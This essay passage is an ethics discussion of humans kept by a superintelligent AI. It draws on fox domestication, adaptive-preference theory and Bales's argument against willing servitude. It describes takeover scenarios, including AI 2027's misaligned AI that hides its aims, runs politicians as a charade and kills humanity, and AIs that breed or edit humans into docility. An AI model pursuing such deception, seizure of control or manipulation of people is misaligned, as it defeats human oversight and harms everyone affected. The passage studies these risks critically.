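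Without such help, humans could probably follow the outline of many of a superintelligence's plans but not check the details. They already accept some results this way. In 1976 two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map. The proof had well over a thousand special cases, and mathematicians understood the method but trusted the computer to check them. A keeper whose plans were all like that would be further above humans than any human expert is, but not nearly as far as humans are above ants.

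### Speed and copying

Deutsch calls it a fallacy to worry about AI running on ever faster hardware, because the same technology will speed up human thought. But humans in AI custody could use that technology only if their keeper allowed it. Without it, the gap in speed between them and the AI would be much wider than the one between humans and their animals, which is small and sometimes favors the animal, as when a cat hits a toy before its owner has moved.

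Suppose, for illustration, that an AI thought a thousand times as fast as a person. A minute's wait for an answer would be like nearly 17 hours to it, and a month of public debate like 83 years. It wouldn't necessarily get impatient, since it could do other things in the meantime, as foresters do while oaks grow. But if waiting had serious drawbacks, it might not wait, and people would then learn of its decisions only after it had carried them out.

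Human keepers can't copy themselves, so we can learn little from kept animals about a keeper that can. A farmer with 20,000 hens can't look closely at each one, so some sick birds go unnoticed. An AI might give every person a copy of itself as a nurse, a tutor or a guard. Deutsch objects that copying is expensive, because a copy needs hardware to run on and so takes a share of what the original owns. The expense might restrain an AI that lived among others on an ordinary income, but it would hardly restrain one that controlled the world's factories.

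Copies of an AI would also tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Zoos differ in how they look after orangutans, so one can learn from another's failures. But if an AI misunderstood something about people, all its copies would probably share the misunderstanding, and humans would be unlikely to find a sympathetic keeper who disagreed with the rest.

An AI could have these advantages without being wiser than humans. Conitzer describes an AI that is vastly faster, or runs on a vastly larger scale, but still understands the world less well in some ways. Deutsch might not count such an AI as a general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts*, he thinks choosing their own motivations sets people apart, but he would accept a model as generally intelligent if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem.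 Humans kept by an AI that was merely faster than them might recognize that it was making a mistake but be too slow to stop it.

### Knowing what people need

The San Diego keepers had to guess from an orangutan's behaviour why he kept climbing out of his enclosure. An AI that had learned from most of what people have written would already know a great deal about grief, boredom and toothache, and could ask people about the rest. No keeper has ever known as much about the animals in their care. In this respect the gap between AI and humans is narrower than the gap between humans and animals, so humans would have a better chance than animals of getting what they need from a keeper that wants to provide it.

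But people share with other mammals a body that gets hungry and feels pain. Conitzer raises the possibility that an AI might surpass humans at every intellectual task and still not know what it is like to be human, or to be conscious at all. Such an AI would be like the scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows everything about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, so she doesn't know what it is like to see red.

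It is unclear how much this would matter in practice. Midwives who have never given birth can be excellent at their work, because they have learned what helps from textbooks and from other women. But they have all felt some other kind of pain, and an AI might never have felt any. It would have to rely more on what people told it, so if it cared how they felt, it would have a strong reason to listen.

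### Consent, complaint and correction

If Deutsch is right, an AI could get real consent to almost anything by teaching people what they needed to know. This might take years, and an AI in a hurry might claim that people could never understand. That would be an excuse if Deutsch is right, but Conitzer's view allows that it could be true. If it were true, people could agree only to let the AI look after them in general, much as a patient agrees to an operation without being able to follow it. But a patient can get a second opinion from another surgeon, and humans might have no other superintelligence to consult.

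Complaining requires much less understanding. People can tell that a shoe pinches without knowing how to make one. Humans could complain in detail about anything that hurt, however far ahead their keeper was, while an animal can do little more than cry out or refuse its food. But humans might mistake a harm the AI had caused for bad luck, or not know to ask for a cure it had decided not to offer. Ants would blame the anteaters for an attack, not the humans who had bred and released them. Ants dying of the fungus wouldn't complain that they had no antifungal, because they would have no idea that one was possible.

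Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that all knowledge grows through guesses and criticism, and that most guesses are wrong at first. On this view, a superintelligence would also make mistakes, and humans could find some of them. Humans can also test a treatment without understanding it, which no animal can do. Doctors have given lithium to people with bipolar disorder for decades without knowing exactly how it works. If an AI offered a new drug, people could give it to a random half of the volunteers and count the deaths in each group. Conitzer's ants are therefore a poor model for decisions whose results people can see and compare, although finding a mistake would not by itself give people the power to make the keeper correct it.

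Some of the largest decisions can't be tested first. Nobody can send half of humanity to other planets for a thousand years and then compare the halves. No experiment can show what people would want if they understood far more than they do, and this question divides the Council in Conitzer's last memoir.

For such decisions, Conitzer thinks a lot depends on whether moral realism is true, that is, whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence is more likely than humans to discover them. But it might discover, in Conitzer's example, that it ought to fill the universe with a society of lizards and let humanity gradually die out. People who couldn't follow its reasoning would be unable to tell whether it had made a moral discovery or a terrible mistake.

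## Could a keeper change humans until they no longer minded?

People who cannot follow a keeper's reasoning can still resent its power, resist it and want their lives to mean something. A very capable keeper might change humans until they no longer reacted this way, much as breeders have changed animals. Dogs descend from wolves, but they usually like living in a city flat, where a wolf would be wretched.

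A keeper could hide the captivity, raise children to accept it, or alter human bodies and brains. If the captivity were hidden, people would still want freedom but wouldn't notice that they lacked it. Upbringing would change what they wanted, and altering their brains could change what they were able to want.

An AI that neither feared humans nor cared about them would have little reason to change them, since their resentment would make no difference to it. An AI that feared a revolt or cared how people felt would have a reason. If custody made people miserable, changing them might take less effort than giving up control. A keeper that wanted nothing for humans except their happiness could therefore be especially likely to alter them.

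### Hiding the captivity

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, with two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company keeps going despite signs that its AI is misaligned. By 2029 a successor called Consensus-1 has no rival. Politicians and managers keep their roles, but only as a charade. Most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and most people think humanity has solved the problem of making AI safe. They know the AI could easily overpower them, but they don't know that it has its own aims and is waiting until it is surer of success. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

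The deception in this scenario prepares for extinction, but a keeper could use the same methods on people it meant to keep alive. Truman's captors had to fake an entire town, whereas an AI could leave almost everything real and conceal only that elections and cabinet meetings no longer decided anything. In the scenario, officials formally keep the power to make high-level decisions and almost always take the AI's advice, which is very good. They could find out whether they were still able to refuse only by refusing something the AI badly wanted, and nobody sees a reason to try.

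People who didn't know they were captive would not organise a revolt, and a prime minister who believed she was governing would keep her sense of purpose. On the surface, they would resemble animals that don't know anyone is keeping them. But the keeper would have to maintain the secret for generations, and if it came out, people would resent the deception as well as the captivity. Many people also think that Truman, in *The Truman Show*, was badly off before he discovered the truth. If they are right, hiding captivity does not remove the harm.

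### Raising people to accept it

Every society teaches children to want some things rather than others. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, nurses show flowers to babies from a servant caste and give them electric shocks, so that they grow up disliking nature, which people can enjoy without buying anything. An AI could be much gentler, for example by raising children who had never heard of a parliament and so would be unlikely to miss one.

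Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, introduced the term "adaptive preference". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* explains that he had in mind cases like the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster considered such preferences irrational because an unconscious process produces them. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees that they undermine autonomy but locates the problem in covert influence, which works only while the person is unaware of it. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if it realised it thought so only because they were out of reach. By contrast, Colburn thinks "character planning", in which someone deliberately learns to enjoy what they can have, may even increase autonomy.

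Colburn's account suggests that a keeper's schools would influence pupils covertly if the keeper had to conceal its methods for them to work, but not if the pupils could learn exactly why they had come to like their situation and still like it.

Some contentment of this kind is shallow. Martha Nussbaum describes poor women in rural India who had not complained about lacking clean water. After a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they demanded water, electricity and a health visitor from the local authorities. Nussbaum thinks the programme changed what the women wanted. Defenders of preference-based theories of wellbeing reply that the women had always preferred clean water and only needed to hear that they could get it. On either account, a little information was enough to end their acceptance.

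Israel's kibbutzim, or communal farms, tried a much more thorough programme, with a similar result. For decades many had children sleep in communal houses, partly to weaken the hold of the private family. By the end of the 1990s all had stopped, often at the urging of parents who had grown up in those houses.

Unlike the kibbutzim, an AI could control everything people heard, and there would be no neighbouring towns where families lived differently. But as long as upbringing was its only tool, every child would still be born with the same human temperament, and the AI would have to start again with each one.

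### The Russian foxes

Breeding can change temperament itself. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk, Siberia. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the first 40 years of the experiment, which Trut's group continued after Belyaev's death. It started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter tested each pup monthly from the age of one month by offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The researchers scored the foxes at seven or eight months and let only the tamest breed, in later years no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. They didn't train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any change would come from breeding.

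By the sixth generation, some foxes were so friendly that the researchers had to add a new top class, the "domesticated elite". These foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. About 2% of pups behaved like this in the sixth generation and 10% in the next, according to Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog*. The later figures below are Trut's. The conversion assumes 25 years for a human generation and 75 for a lifetime.

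| Generation | Foxes in the tamest class | Same number of human generations | In human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 2% | 150 years | 2 |
| 10 | 18% | 250 years | about 3 |
| 20 | 35% | 500 years | nearly 7 |
| 30–35 | 70–80% | 750–875 years | 10–12 |

The founding foxes in Belyaev's experiment were already farm-bred, although people often describe it as turning wild foxes into pets within ten generations. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. A 1922 photograph shows a fur promoter, Leo Frank, holding a fox in his arms, and six years later he supplied 65 pairs to start Russia's fur farms. Many genes for friendliness were probably common in this stock already, so Belyaev only had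 to concentrate them. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

Lord and colleagues mainly dispute the claim that selection for tameness produces floppy ears and patchy coats. They accept that the tame foxes inherit a different social development. The foxes' history does mean that the figures overstate how fast a truly wild species would change. I doubt that they overstate it for humans. Humans already live peacefully in large groups, and their temperaments differ a good deal, partly for genetic reasons, so a keeper would have plenty of variation to work with.

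Animal breeders estimate the speed of selection with the formula *R* = *h*² × *S*. *R* is how much the average rises in one generation, *h*² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average. Trut's group found that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to a person. If the same figure held for docility in humans and only the more docile half had children, these parents would be about 0.8 standard deviations above average. Docility would then rise by 0.35 × 0.8, or 0.28 standard deviations, per generation. After four generations, or a century, the average person would be more docile than about 87% of people are today.

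Selection as strict as Belyaev's would be much harder to apply to humans. If only a fifth of women had children, each would need to have about ten children to keep the population level. Forbidding most people to have children would also be likely to provoke the revolt that the breeding was meant to prevent.

Friendliness towards a keeper also doesn't show contentment with captivity. The tame foxes do seem to be less afraid, not just better at hiding fear. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review of research on fur animals, reports that foxes from a tame line had less of the stress hormone cortisol than ordinary Finnish farm foxes, both before and after being caught and held, though each group had fewer than 20 animals. But neither this comparison nor Belyaev's test measured whether the foxes minded living in a cage. People bred to be fond of their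 keeper might still be bored.

Thousands of years of breeding have not made dogs fully compliant either. As Human Progress points out, they still bite, disobey and resist going to the vet.

### Editing instead of breeding

Breeders have to wait for each generation to grow up and show its temperament, and they can only choose among the genes their animals already carry. An AI with much more advanced biotechnology would not have these limits. *Are we the Wolves now?* (2025), a forum post about AI breeding humans, suggests that gene editing and artificial wombs would let it skip this slow process. Editing embryos could in principle produce, in one generation, a change that would take breeders centuries. Altering adults' brains would not require a new generation at all. Doctors can already change some patients' moods within minutes by stimulating the brain through electrodes, though only crudely.

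The main limit would then be the keeper's knowledge. Trut warns that traits such as friendliness depend on complex systems of genes, so changing them can disrupt other parts of an animal. Resentment in humans is probably just as entangled with other traits. An AI that removed it might also remove ambition, or the anger people feel when someone mistreats a stranger. A superintelligence could perhaps separate these traits, if it had a reason to make the effort.

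At the end of the race story in *AI 2027*, after almost everyone has died, the AI fills the earth with laboratories and data centres. It also makes human-like creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit all day in something like an office, reading reports of what is happening and "excitedly approving of everything", which satisfies some of the AI's drives. The AI engineers these creatures when no humans are left, though people sometimes remember them as bred from survivors. It also keeps scans of some human brains in storage.

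This is a warning about what an AI might want from people. Human approval plays a large part in training AI, so an AI could end up valuing approval rather than the people who give it. It would then have no reason to do the difficult work of making real humans content. The story is one guess among many, as its writers stress, and the creatures appear in only one sentence.

In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a milder version in which the AI preserves humanity but edits humans to be "more palatable to it". In another example, the AI lets humanity grow and change but steers the changes towards its own odd preferences. Each generation would differ a little from its parents and feel normal to itself, so no one would have to suffer an obvious assault. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that neither scenario will happen.

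A. Nobody, an essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks an AI devoted to a single task might keep a small human population as caretakers, to step in as a last resort if its own systems failed, and would keep them content for stability. But caretakers have to notice when something is wrong, so an AI that kept humans for this purpose could not safely make them approve of everything.

### Does contentment cancel the harm?

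Suppose a keeper succeeded and its humans were healthy, cheerful and fond of it. Anyone who thinks wellbeing consists of pleasure, or of getting what one wants, should conclude that they were doing well. They would have lost nothing they still valued. They would not miss self-government, just as most people today do not miss hunting mammoths, and they would be puzzled if unaltered humans pitied them.

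This argument is weaker for adults whom the keeper had altered. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, borrows a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is more relaxed and is thriving in her own way, until the dean has her hypnotised to make her mind just like Ann's. Beth may now be happy to spend her evenings in the library. Most people still think that the dean has wronged her and that she is less autonomous than Ann, although the two now want the same things. Beth did lose something she valued, and she doesn't complain because the hypnosis removed the values that would have made her complain.

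Consent would make a difference here. A prisoner serving a life sentence might sensibly try to stop longing for the outside world. Colburn allows that someone who fails to do this alone could choose to let an expert change their preferences covertly. If people in custody asked the AI to dull their resentment, and understood what they were asking for, the AI would be treating them more as a doctor does than as the dean did, though they could consent only for themselves.

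The harder case is people whom the keeper designed before birth. Elster's fox doesn't describe them, because they never had other values to give up. The philosopher Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences differently, as preferences that conflict with basic flourishing and are formed in conditions unfavourable to it. This definition could cover designed people only if a healthy, cheerful person without freedom counts as failing to flourish, which is the point in dispute.

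Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some preferences are a bad basis for policy and instead judges lives by a list of central human capabilities. Designed humans might lack several of these without minding. But one could ask why a list drawn up for people like us should apply to them. The Indian women stopped accepting their conditions once they knew they could have clean water. If no information would ever make the designed humans want freedom, it is harder to say that they really need it.

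Contentment would be poor evidence that the changed humans' lives were going well. People with a rare inherited condition cannot feel pain, and as children they often burn themselves or walk on broken bones without noticing. They are hurt even though they don't complain. Similarly, if a keeper had removed people's capacity to resent bad treatment, their lack of complaint would be very weak evidence that it treated them well. Someone who thinks that only feelings matter could still reply that an injury that never feels bad and has no bad effects isn't a harm. But even they should want to know whether the keeper had made people happy or had only stopped them from protesting.

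### Willing servants

Bales's paper is about designing AIs that want to serve humans, but much of its argument can also be applied to AIs that change humans to accept custody. Bales imagines AIs that matter morally, think roughly as well as humans and love their work. Nobody forces them to stay, and they have no desires apart from serving. Bales argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, for two reasons.

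1. Everything they want depends on what someone else wants. An AI servant wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares this with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, and finds a lack of self-respect in both cases.
2. They have these desires because the desires suit their maker. All desires have causes, including genes and parents, but Bales thinks it is different when someone creates a person to be a tool.

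The creatures in *AI 2027* fail on both counts, since they exist to approve of whatever the AI does. Humans changed only to tolerate custody would be a less clear case. They might want to play football, write songs and bring up children, and those desires would not depend on the keeper's wishes. Bales defends the breeding of Labradors partly on the ground that the dogs have many desires unrelated to people. By the same reasoning, these humans would keep much of their autonomy.

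The second reason would still apply to them if the keeper had made them docile for its own convenience, but much less if it had acted for their sake. Bales suspects that a designed being can be autonomous if its maker chose its goals with its flourishing in mind and left it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue them. An AI that edited out panic attacks could meet both conditions. An AI that made people unable to question its rule could not, even if it meant well, because they would have no freedom to decide about the rule that shaped the rest of their lives.

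If altered humans stayed when they were free to leave, that would be weak evidence that they did not mind being kept. They might stay because they liked their keeper or because it had made them unable to manage without it. Trut reports that several tame foxes escaped from the farm for days but all came back, probably because they could not have survived in the wild.

Bales also answers the objection that the designed beings have no complaint because they would not otherwise have existed. He rejects its assumption that an act is wrong only if it leaves someone worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may do wrong even if she ends up no worse off. A more serious case, from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, is a couple who have a child only in order to sell it into slavery. Almost everyone thinks this is wrong, even if the child's life is better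 than no life. Bales explains the wrong by saying that the child lacks autonomy, a central good that a flourishing life needs.

The example of the slave child is powerful, perhaps partly because we picture a child who suffers and longs to be free. If we imagine instead that the child will be delighted with every day of its life, some of the horror goes. The rest is mostly disgust at the parents for treating a person as something to sell. That disgust supports Bales's claim that the makers act wrongly better than it supports the claim that the child's life goes badly.

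Bales also admits that autonomy may matter to humans only because of some feature of human psychology, in which case it might not matter to AIs. This possibility makes no difference for unaltered humans, who have that psychology, but it is crucial for altered humans because the keeper might have removed the feature that made autonomy important. Bales thinks that autonomy matters for any being sophisticated enough to act for reasons. If so, altered humans who could still think as we do would be owed autonomy whether or not they wanted it.

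### Wolves and dogs

The possibility that a keeper could change humans is a problem for anyone who takes comfort from contented pets. Unlike dogs, humans as they are now can know that they are captive, fight it, and feel that their lives have lost their point. If a keeper removed those abilities, the comparison with dogs might become accurate, but the people might no longer be what anyone had hoped would survive. Dogs are themselves the result of such a change, so a happy dog shows that a keeper can end up with happy animals, but not that the wolves it started with would have been happy in its house.

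Dogs are far more successful than wolves by numbers, with several hundred million dogs and only a few hundred thousand wolves. Yet conservationists in Italy worry about wolves mating with stray dogs, because they want wolves to survive as wolves. Many people feel the same about humanity. If a keeper changed humans into contented pets, they would not think humanity had escaped extinction, even if they agreed that the pets' lives were worth living.

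However, change alone can't be the objection. A medieval monk would probably find modern Europeans godless and hardly recognisable, but few of us think humanity failed to survive the change. Parents also love children who reject many of their parents' beliefs. The loss people would mind is harder to identify, but a good candidate is the ability to keep changing their minds, including about who should be in charge.

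A keeper could leave that ability alone and still make custody easier to bear, for example by curing depression or helping people to sleep. People with these changes would still be recognisably human, and some of their children might come to hate custody. A keeper would have to remove the ability itself to be certain that nobody ever would.
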